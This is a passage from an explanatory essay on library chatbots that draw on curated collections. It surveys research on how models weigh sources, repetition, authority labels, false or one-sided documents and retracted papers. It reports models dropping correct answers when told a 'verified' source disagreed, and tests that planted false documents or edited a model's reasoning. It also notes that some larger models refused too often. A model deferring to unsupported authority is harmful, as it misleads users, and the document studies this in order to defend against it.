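where A is the detail in one of the tables. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 65% when A comes from a government agency and the other detail from a social media user, the model has a 15-point preference for the agency. The subtraction removes any leaning towards A that has nothing to do with the source. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a table for its position.

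All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above named individuals and social media users, and government agencies came first overall. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Nothing in the tables showed which detail was right, so the best answer was that nobody could tell. When the researchers offered that option, seven of the models gave it an average probability below 4%, and only four gave it more than 40%.

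Asking a model which sources it favors isn't a reliable way to find out. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, in 38 of 195 comparisons the reply contradicted the preference the model had shown when choosing between tables.

### The same claim twice

Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government agency against a social media claim with extra support, which they presented in three ways:

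| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One table that names two users | 6 points |
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |

Repeating a claim adds no evidence, but it changed the models' preferences about five times as much as adding a second source did. When the table containing the social media claim appeared twice, all 13 models favoured that claim over the government's, even when both copies came from the same user.

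A library's software could cause this kind of repetition by accident. By default, OpenAI's software splits documents into passages that overlap by half, so most sentences appear in two of them, and a search may return both. Hale's claim could then gain weight just because of how the software split his report. Removing exact duplicates is easy, but it's harder to detect the same claim in different words.

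Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and trained a copy of it to minimize

loss = 0.2 × D(no repetition) + 0.8 × D(one table repeated)

Here D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those the original model gave without repetition. The first term keeps the copy's other preferences roughly as they were. The second penalizes the copy if a repeated table changes its answer.

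Schuster and colleagues trained the copy on newspapers and individuals, then prompted it to consider the sources and tested it on government agencies and social media users. In one test, a government claim competed with a repeated claim that had no source. The effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, but the preference for the government also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. They tried this on only one small model. The method also preserves the original model's ranking of sources, whether or not that ranking is good.

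### Is deference to official sources a virtue?

Trusting an institution over an individual is often justified. A civil registry, for example, is more likely than a stranger online to have someone's date of birth right. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they don't recommend the models' ranking of sources as a standard, because private interests can capture an institution and people with little power can be more credible than the official account.

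In the district office's papers, Hale speaks for the government and the villagers are private individuals, so the ranking would place his account of why they left above theirs. His office's lease register may still be the best source for the date of the lease. A ranking by type doesn't account for the fact that a source can be reliable on one question and not on another.

Deference can also be dangerous in medicine. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 models on false medical advice. The models accepted the advice 46.1% of the time when doctors had inserted it into real hospital discharge notes, but only 8.9% of the time in Reddit posts. (Mount Sinai, the hospital group behind the study, puts the number of models at nine in its announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*) The Reddit posts contained real myths, which the models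 may have learned to reject, so the difference in source may not explain the whole gap.

But the prompt's wording also mattered. Models accepted false advice more often when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, and almost 20 percentage points less often when the prompt added that many people supported it. Models may therefore discount popularity when someone cites it as an argument but still give extra weight to a claim that appears twice.

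Calling a source "verified" can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a note that a verified source gave a particular wrong answer. In seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. In most of the models, a user's claim to be an expert had less effect.

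The note contained no evidence. A library that describes every passage as verified may therefore make its chatbot more likely to repeat a typing error. Recording what somebody checked, such as the date on the title page, would be more informative, though models might defer to that as well.

Kumar and Chopra reduced the deference by removing the part of a model's internal state that responds to endorsements. In Qwen3.5-27B, this cut agreement with a wrong source on trivia questions from 42.7% to 5.2%. However, they didn't test whether the model still accepted corrections from a correct source. For a library to work, the model has to reject wrong sources and still accept correct ones.

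### Do provenance labels help?

Archivists record who made a document and why, and a library could attach some of this to each passage. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, tested a simple version with four models. They labelled each retrieved fact with the dates between which it was true, a confidence score, any disagreement between sources, and the source's web address. Then they counted how often the models mentioned each label in their written reasoning. These are the figures for GPT-4.1-mini:

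| Label | With an ordinary prompt | With a prompt to use the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of validity | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence score | 14% | 70% |
| Disagreement | 15% | 18% |
| Source | 0% | 3% |

The dates raised the average score of two GPT-4.1 models by 22 points out of 100 on questions about who held a position or played for a team at a given time. The confidence scores didn't help, and reversing all of them made no difference to accuracy.

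Telling GPT-4.1-mini to use the labels lowered its score on these questions by 19 points. When asked which team Peyton Manning played for in 2012, the model answered the Indianapolis Colts, which had a high confidence score and a start date of 2010. The correct answer, the Denver Broncos, had a lower confidence score and a start date of 2012.

The 0% for sources is compatible with the clear response to sources that Schuster and colleagues found, because they measured changes in the answers, and a source can affect an answer without appearing in the model's reasoning. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a hint of this themselves. On one set of questions that required several steps, adding the source details raised scores by about 5 points, although the details never appeared in the model's reasoning. About 40% of that gain came from removing an unhelpful identification number at the same time.

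The source labels also contained very little information. A web address doesn't show that Hale was defending a lease he had granted. A plain sentence saying so might work better, particularly since the models did better with simple formats than with heavily structured ones, but somebody would have to test it.

Another option is to rank search results partly by reliability. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each passage's relevance by a reliability score for its type of source. In an invented example, a passage with relevance 0.8 and reliability 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below one with relevance 0.6 and reliability 0.9, which scores 0.54. Readers can at least inspect and dispute the reliability scores. But if the library rated government reports above petitions, Hale would again rank higher.

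### Do models notice that documents disagree?

In a sense, models can. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of 16 models as they read retrieved documents. The classifier could reliably detect whether the documents answered the question, fell short or contradicted each other. But when prompted to make this judgement themselves, smaller models tended to answer regardless and larger ones refused too often. Neither handled contradictions well.

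Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that contradictions in the evidence barely affected a model's stated confidence. When GPT-4o answered science questions with good evidence, its stated confidence averaged 98.6%. After the researchers added sentences that contradicted part of the evidence, the average was 97.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly fell either, so its answers usually agreed with the correct evidence, but its stated confidence gave users almost no sign that the evidence conflicted.

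### Telling the model to check

A library can ask its chatbot to look for conflicts. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* compared several prompts on 2,250 questions with false documents. One prompt told the model to use the document unless it conflicted with established facts. Another had the model give the document's answer, then its own from memory, and check whether they differed. If they did, the model identified the claim responsible, judged whether that claim contradicted established facts, and chose an answer.

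These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, by the type of change that made the document false:

| Method | Swapped name | Logical contradiction | Shifted date | Distracting evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Prompt to check for conflicts | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
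| Step-by-step comparison | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

Both prompts helped a lot with swapped names and logical contradictions. For shifted dates and distracting evidence, the differences from ordinary RAG were within the margin of error. The library's typing error is a wrong date, so this result is discouraging.

The model did better with false documents than with none. Many of the edits changed one claim and left other evidence for the right answer in place, so these documents were less misleading than a text that is wrong throughout. The researchers tested documents closer to that kind of text with 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For each question, the only document stated the misconception as fact. Ordinary RAG got 15.0% right, and step-by-step comparison got 62.0%. The researchers didn't run these questions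 without a document, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the documents caused.

But step-by-step comparison cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2% when the documents were unedited. If 1% of a collection's documents were false, ordinary RAG would get about 84.7% of questions right and step-by-step comparison about 67.3%. By these figures, the comparison would improve accuracy only if more than about 54% of the documents were false.

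A likely reason is that the model's memory was often wrong. It answered fewer than half of the questions correctly without a document, so if it compares documents with its memory and sometimes chooses memory, it will reject many true documents. The simpler prompt may do less damage, but a library should test it on true documents before adopting it.

Another problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the false documents and answered the questions, which could have biased the results. When the researchers repeated the test with three Claude models, ordinary RAG scored between 76.0% and 79.4%, and the comparison added only 2 to 5 points. The Claude models may be better at rejecting false documents in general, or only those written by another model.

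The written comparison doesn't always explain the answer, either. When the researchers inserted a line into the model's reasoning saying that there was no conflict and that it would trust the document completely, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the Claude models' accuracy barely changed. So a librarian who read Claude's comparison might learn little about how it reached its answer.

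### Accurate but one-sided collections

Checking for false claims can't reveal that a collection has left out one side of an argument. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this using 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. They added model-written documents that argued for only one side of each topic. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and concluded that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources.

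A separate model judged whether each answer supported one side, opposed it or was neutral. The stance score is

stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) / all answers

If 90 of 210 answers support a side, 60 oppose it and 60 are neutral, the score is 30/210, or about 0.14. Refusals don't count. Without the added documents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.04. Its score was 0.12 when supporting documents made up an average of 6.4% of the material arguing for or against each topic, and 0.37 when they made up 18.9%. Adding opposing documents instead moved the score to −0.13 and −0.33. Four models from other companies also shifted towards whichever side had the extra documents.

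The search made the imbalance worse. At the 18.9% level, the added documents filled 35% of the model's five passage slots when they were supporting and 28% when they were opposing. Someone could also tamper with a collection, so a library should control who can add to it.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies at this level. In the first, they warned the model in its prompt that its documents might be unbalanced. In the second, they used a small classifier to choose two supporting passages, two opposing ones and one neutral one.

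| Method | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five passages | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five passages and the prompt | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Balanced passages | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Balanced passages and the prompt | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The prompt alone had little effect because it couldn't supply the missing arguments. Most of the effect came from balancing the passages, even though the model still received about one of the added documents per question.

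A score near zero means only that supporting and opposing answers were about equally common, so each answer could still be one-sided. But there is some evidence that individual answers improved. In a test without the added documents, another model rated how well each answer covered the arguments, and the average rating rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 with both remedies.

As with balancing a search by gender, using equal numbers of passages from each side suits only questions that are really open, so a person has to decide which questions to balance. The method also needs enough documents from both sides. If it can't find them in the top 50 search results, it fills the remaining places with the highest-ranked passages, even if they all support the same side.

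## Who curates the collections, and how are mistakes in them corrected?

Curators have to decide which questions are open before a library can balance the passages on them. They also have to notice errors, such as a wrong date on a thesis. For the collections that AI systems use today, the curators are mostly volunteers, physicians, officials, librarians and office staff, and most of the rules they follow are older than chatbots.

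### Wikipedia's volunteers

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and past versions stay public. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how well editors handle retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a scientific paper. They found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English site. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction, and 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The other 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

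The citations in the first two groups needed repair, and they remained unrepaired for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if an editor removed it or added a warning that readers would see in the article's text. A program called RetractionBot also flags retracted papers in the list of references, and editors tended to repair flagged citations sooner. They were slower to repair citations of widely cited papers, possibly because those papers seemed more authoritative.

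This strict definition of a repair is appropriate when a language model uses the articles. When software splits an article into passages, the bot's notice will usually end up in a different passage from the claim it concerns, so the model may receive the claim without the notice.

Shi and colleagues also point out that no single contributor is accountable for any particular claim. A librarian who spots an error can fix it within a minute, but nobody has a duty to look for errors.

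### UpToDate's physicians

UpToDate, the medical reference site that supplied the drug doses for ClashEval, relies on named experts. According to its *Editorial Policy*, an editor-in-chief for each specialty recruits section editors, who help select the authors. At least two other physicians review each topic, which lists its contributors' names, affiliations and disclosed interests. Editors follow more than 450 journals and revise topics continuously. They also review comments from readers, but the policy sets no deadline for correcting errors.

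UpToDate's staff turn topics into shorter guides, such as decision pathways, and link each guide to its source topic. When they revise a topic, they also review the guides linked to it. Chatbot builders could copy this rule. A chatbot's index and saved summaries need similar links because they are copies of source text that may later change.

The policy also forbids outside contributors from using generative AI to write or maintain content. This lowers the risk that one model's mistakes will become another model's reference text.

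A vetted page can still contain opinion. When there are no good studies, UpToDate's experts base their advice on clinical experience and on how the disease works. They write "we recommend" for strong advice and "we suggest" for weak advice, and most of their graded advice is weak. A chatbot that changed "we suggest" to "doctors recommend" would make the advice sound stronger than it is, even though it cited the right page.

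UpToDate also depends on other curators. Where good, recent systematic reviews exist, its physicians may rely on them instead of going through every study themselves. If a journal later retracts a study included in one of those reviews, the reviewers may have to redo their analysis before the physicians can revise their page.

### Laws, archives and company documents

The European Union corrects a published law by issuing a corrigendum, a notice that gives the correct wording. Gracia (2026) explains in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* that the corrigendum leaves the original publication unchanged. A reader who opens the original will therefore find an official document that still contains the mistake. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also offers consolidated versions that include the corrections.

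Commercial legal publishers sell databases of laws and court decisions and add their own warnings to the entries. Westlaw's KeyCite and LexisNexis's Shepard's, for example, mark decisions that later courts have overruled.

Archives have a different problem, because they should preserve the original errors in historical newspapers. They can correct only their descriptions or transcriptions of the pages. They can also publish what is missing, which matters a great deal for the Swiss newspaper collection described below.

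Companies rarely publish their rules for the documents their chatbots draw on, but they may still be liable for the chatbots' errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, even though another page on the airline's website had the correct policy.

| Collection | Who selects and checks | Who pays | When texts change | How people correct an error | Known gaps |
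|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Volunteers, with help from bots | Donors | At any time | Any editor can change the article | Many retracted papers without a warning in the text |
| UpToDate | Physicians whom its editors recruit | Subscribers | Continuously | Readers comment and editors review | Good studies on some questions |
| EU law | EU institutions | Taxpayers | When the EU amends or corrects an act | A corrigendum, with the original left in place | Corrections in other people's copies |
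| Commercial legal databases | The publisher's staff | Law firms and other subscribers | As new laws and decisions appear | Editors update the text or add a warning | Hard for outsiders to check |
| Swiss newspaper collection | A public library and researchers | Mostly public funds | The scans stay fixed, but the transcription can change | Compare the transcription with the scan | Most of 1914 to 1949 |
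| A company's own documents | Its staff | The company | When staff revise them | Depends on the company | Seldom public |

### Audits of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, is the best-known audit of products built on professional collections. They asked about 200 legal questions of research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate invented cases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated in 43% of its answers. The rate was lower for the tools with collections, at about 17% for the better ones and 33% for Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool, but lawyers still had to check every answer.

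A later audit had better results. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialized products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Answers counted as accurate if they were correct in substance and contained no errors. LawNext's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of each other. Alexi reports in a press release that its accuracy was 80% and the lawyers' was 71%.

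A four-point gap on 200 questions could easily be due to chance, so the audit provides little evidence that a specialized legal product is more accurate than a general chatbot. Alexi reports that it was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law, which is where a good legal collection should help most. An accuracy of 80% means that about 40 of the 200 answers were partly or entirely wrong.

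The two audits don't show whether the products from 2024 have improved. *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, an article in the legal technology press, points out that all the market leaders were missing from the second audit.

### Audits of research tools

Search tools for scientists did worse on a narrower test. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The first three asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. The last two asked whether the journal had retracted the paper and why. A tool passed for a given paper only if it answered all five questions correctly.

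ChatGPT 5 passed the test for eight of the 15 papers, more than any other tool. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, all built for research, passed it for none. SciSpace also included retracted papers without a warning in its overviews or lists for eight of the 15 topics, compared with two for Microsoft Copilot.

Labenbacher and colleagues separately tested OpenEvidence, a medical tool for health professionals. It was reliable on topic overviews but passed on only two of 13 papers.

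The specialized tools may have failed because several rely on databases that their owners don't regularly update with retractions, although the study couldn't confirm this. If so, an outdated collection of scientific papers was worse for this purpose than a general chatbot with broader access. The pass mark was strict and the sample was small. The tests ran between June and September 2025, so the exact ranking is probably out of date.

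Specialized tools also differ a lot in how often they refer to retracted papers. According to the research blog beSpacific, *MIT Technology Review* tested several with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit's answers referred to five of the papers, Perplexity's to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA's to 17.

### Half a million pieces of Swiss newspapers

Archives have begun to build their own question-answering systems. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) used 500,000 segments from nine newspapers and magazines, dating from 1762 to 2001, that the Cantonal and University Library of Lausanne had scanned. Coverage is nearly continuous from the late 18th century to 1913, then sparse until a block from the 1950s. Someone who asked how these papers reported the Second World War might get an answer based on an article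 written ten years later.

The system keeps much of the information an archivist would want. It records each segment's issue, page and date, and the coordinates of its text on the scanned page, so a reader can check an answer against the original.

The searchable text isn't exactly what the scanner produced, because the researchers had a language model correct errors in it. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image into text, makes many mistakes with old type. In one notice it turned "pain et de la viande", French for bread and meat, into "paim et de la viamde". On 94 snippets that people had transcribed by hand, the correction method the researchers chose for the system cut the share of wrong words from 12.3% to 7.0%.

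Some models made the text worse. With the same OCR software, Qwen3 32B raised the share of wrong characters from 3.7% to 4.8%, partly by adding text of its own. A wrong word that reads fluently is much harder to notice than an obvious mistake like "paim". A model also writes the titles, summaries and keywords attached to each segment, so the system should keep them clearly separate from the newspaper's words.

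Konstantinidis and colleagues tested several kinds of search with 384 questions. These results are for ten retrieved segments per question. The ranking score would be 100% if the most relevant segments always came first.

| Search method | Ranking score | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 66.0% | 56.2% |
| Keywords and vectors | 74.4% | 61.4% |
| Keywords, vectors and reranking | 84.9% | 63.6% |
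| The same, with AI-corrected text | 87.1% | 65.9% |

Most of the improvement came from better search, and correcting the text added only about two points to each score. Answers improved less than half as much as the ranking did.

The correctness score is not the percentage of right answers. It is calculated as

correctness = 0.75 × agreement on facts + 0.25 × similarity in meaning

An answer with every fact wrong could still score 20% if its similarity to the reference answer was 0.8. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and marked the answers, and nobody reports checking its marking against historians' judgements. The table is good evidence that one search method beats another, but weaker evidence of how much a historian could trust the answers.

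### Recording why a source turned up

*TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) describes a system that finds sources and leaves the historian to interpret them. (It is unrelated to the training method of the same name.) The system searches French parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers from 1887, and 24 researchers at six institutions have access to it.

A model splits a question into smaller ones, each aimed at one part of the collection. It then searches, reads the passages it finds, and accepts, rejects or holds each one. For every document it returns, the system records the smaller question, the search that found the document, and the model's reason for accepting it (at most 120 characters).

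On 1,752 test questions, the top ten results contained an average of 85.6% of the documents they should have, compared with 73.4% for an ordinary vector search. The difference was largest for questions that compared viewpoints across sources, where the figures were 67.4% and 30.2%. Why the villagers left their valley is such a question, because a good answer needs both Hale's report and the petition. Searching each part of the collection separately makes the petition more likely to be found, provided the model accepts it.

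That judgement was the weak point. The system had found 36.8% of the missing documents but rejected them as irrelevant, and it never found another 36.5%. The stored history could help a historian catch wrong rejections, but Bian and colleagues haven't yet tested whether it saves experts time or makes them trust the system more.

The searches cost about two cents per question. The questions all concerned a single year, so the results may not hold for other archives.

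### A chatbot for a small collection

ShareMusic, a Swedish organization for inclusive performing arts, has a collection of scientific articles, recordings, newsletters and blog posts. *Co-creation of AI technology, empowering curators of cultural heritage information* (Scharnhorst, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a local chatbot that answers questions about this collection. With each answer, the chatbot lists the datasets it used.

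The curators designed their own descriptive fields, including the art form and how people can interact with an item. They can also group items by event or project, which preserves some context that a plain text search would lose. Running the chatbot locally gives the organization more choice of model.

Scharnhorst and colleagues report no accuracy figures and leave the question of whether users will accept the chatbot to later studies. Funding is also uncertain, because the European project that supported the work ran only from 2022 to 2025, and somebody has to maintain the collection after that.

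### A quiet retraction

Many things have to go right before a correction changes a chatbot's answer, as one real case shows. In June 2021 a journal retracted a paper it had published in 2020, after a reader found errors in the analysis. The website Retraction Watch wrote one post about the retraction, and no other journal article mentioned it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay checked how several search tools handled this paper.

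First, the retraction has to reach the databases, which seems to work fairly well. Retraction Watch's list is free to download, and when Gracia looked up 397 other retracted papers in OpenAlex, a large public index of research, 392 were flagged as retracted.

Next, each search tool has to copy that flag into its own index. Undermind's index had the word "RETRACTED" in the paper's title, and its answer mentioned the retraction. It did not mention the retraction of a more famous paper, whose title in its index lacked the word. Ai2 Scholar QA warned about the famous paper, apparently because other articles discussed the problems, but summarized the less famous one without mentioning the retraction.

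The software then has to carry the flag from the index into the answer. Tay found that scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant could retrieve a record that curators had correctly flagged and still summarize the paper without the warning.

Tay tested only two papers, too few to show how often each failure occurs. But even small failure rates add up. If a warning has a 95% chance of being passed on at each of five independent steps, it reaches the reader 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time.

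### Old copies

A user may also have saved the paper before the retraction. Tay uploaded an old copy to Google's NotebookLM, to ChatGPT with the o3 model and to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a summary. None of them gave a warning. When he uploaded a newer copy with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages, they gave a warning only if he asked directly. These models are no longer current, but a system that reads only the uploaded file still can't detect a retraction that isn't marked in it.

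Legal texts have the same problem. The French version of an EU directive on working time in road transport originally required employers to keep records for at least one year. The corrected version requires two. Gracia found the old text in a legal dataset used for training models and on the web. Of the 2,082 corrections to EU laws that he could check in that dataset, 95.5% were missing, so the mistakes they fixed were still there. He also confirmed that web pages still contained at least 124 mistakes that had been corrected in the laws, 113 of them outside the EU's own sites.

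An AI model produced most of the readings in the study, and a law student checked only some examples. Gracia co-founded a company that makes knowledge tools for businesses, so he has an interest in the problem. However, he published the data, and the basic comparison of old and corrected wording is fairly easy for others to repeat.

The library's own correction could fail in a similar way. If a librarian changes the date of Kalai's dissertation from 2005 to 2001 in the catalogue, the search index will still contain 2005 until the software processes the record again. Any saved summary or answer may also keep the old date. The librarian should update the index and any saved text, then ask the chatbot for the date again.

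### The model's own memory

Even if every copy in the collection is now correct, the model may still retain the old version or may never have learned of the correction.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 retracted papers. He chose papers that had received a lot of public attention and been retracted well before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS-120B recognized 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 recognized 16%, and DeepSeek R1 recognized 12%. When the models did recognize a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

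The models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling a paper in good standing retracted. Given only titles and abstracts, they did so in 28 of nearly 49,000 usable answers about such papers. Their answers often mentioned that the text showed no sign of a retraction, so they seem to have relied on the prompt rather than on what they had learned in training. Three papers in the comparison group had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models detected this in eight of nine attempts with the full text. At least when the question was about retraction, a label in the title helped the models far more than years of publicity.

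Gracia ran a similar test with corrected laws. Five models each answered 59 questions without documents. Of the 295 answers, 127 gave either the original or the corrected version, and 45% of those gave the original, mistaken one, which is close to what guessing would produce. But only one of the 295 answers included an explicit "I don't know".

He then gave the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. The result depended on the labels:

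| Information with the two passages | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Name of the law and location of the passage | 53.4% |
| Dates, and which passage came from the corrigendum | 92.9% |

Without the date labels, the four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. With the labels, they chose the corrected version at least 99% of the time, while the smaller Mistral 7B chose it only 65% of the time. On questions where a model had earlier given the mistaken version from memory, the labels raised the success rate from 48% to 91%.

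Unlike most tests of knowledge conflicts, this one used a true document to contradict a mistake the model had actually made. But the test was easy, because the prompt stated that one passage came from a correction and the labels identified which one. The mistakes may also have been guesses rather than something the model had learned. Comparing a model trained on legal texts with its base version didn't show that the errors came from those texts.

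Libraries should therefore put a document's status in the passage itself. "Corrected on 3 May; replaces the earlier date of 2005" is more useful than "2001" alone, particularly if the search also finds an old copy. Tay recommends that research tools exclude retracted papers by default and offer a mode that includes them with a clear warning. That mode is important for historians of science, who may need a retracted paper because it was wrong.

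### Public, professional and commercial curators

The main argument for public curators is that outsiders can check their work. Shi and colleagues could measure how long errors stayed in Wikipedia only because every past version is public, and Gracia could count missing corrections because the EU publishes its corrections. Private collections may look better partly because outsiders can't check them this way. Libraries can also use public collections for free.

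But people don't always fix the errors they can see. Wikipedia's editors had the information they needed and still took years to deal with many of the retractions. Official bodies have staff with a duty to correct the record, but they may also have a stake in the story, as Hale did, and models already tend to favour official sources. Public funding can also end when a project does.

Professional curators can judge things that a volunteer or a program would probably miss, such as whether a trial was good enough to support a treatment. They also sign their work, so a reader knows whom to ask. But when experts choose other experts, they may all share the same blind spots. UpToDate acknowledges that grading its recommendations involves subjective judgement. Disclosing conflicts of interest helps readers spot financial bias, but it doesn't reveal an assumption that everyone in the field makes.

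A commercial publisher can pay people to keep reading new research after the interesting work is done. This is an advantage because most errors in a good collection will come from things that changed after someone checked them. Subscribers can also demand corrections and cancel if they don't get them.

But the publisher controls who can see and test the collection. The largest companies were absent from the 2025 legal audit, so their customers had no current comparison. Customers can also lose access. In Canada, Leddy Library announced on its *UpToDate* page that the University of Windsor would lose the service after 30 November 2025 because it was moving to a competitor, DynaMed. A chatbot built on UpToDate would then have to switch to DynaMed, and its answers could change even if no medical fact had.

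A library can reduce these risks by combining curators. For a question about a drug, it might use a professional reference and check the papers it cites against the public list of retractions. The library has to curate its own theses, since nobody else has the title pages. In either case, it should name a person who receives error reports and has the authority to change both the document and the chatbot's copy of it. If a vendor runs the chatbot, the contract should state how quickly a correction must appear in the chatbot's answers.
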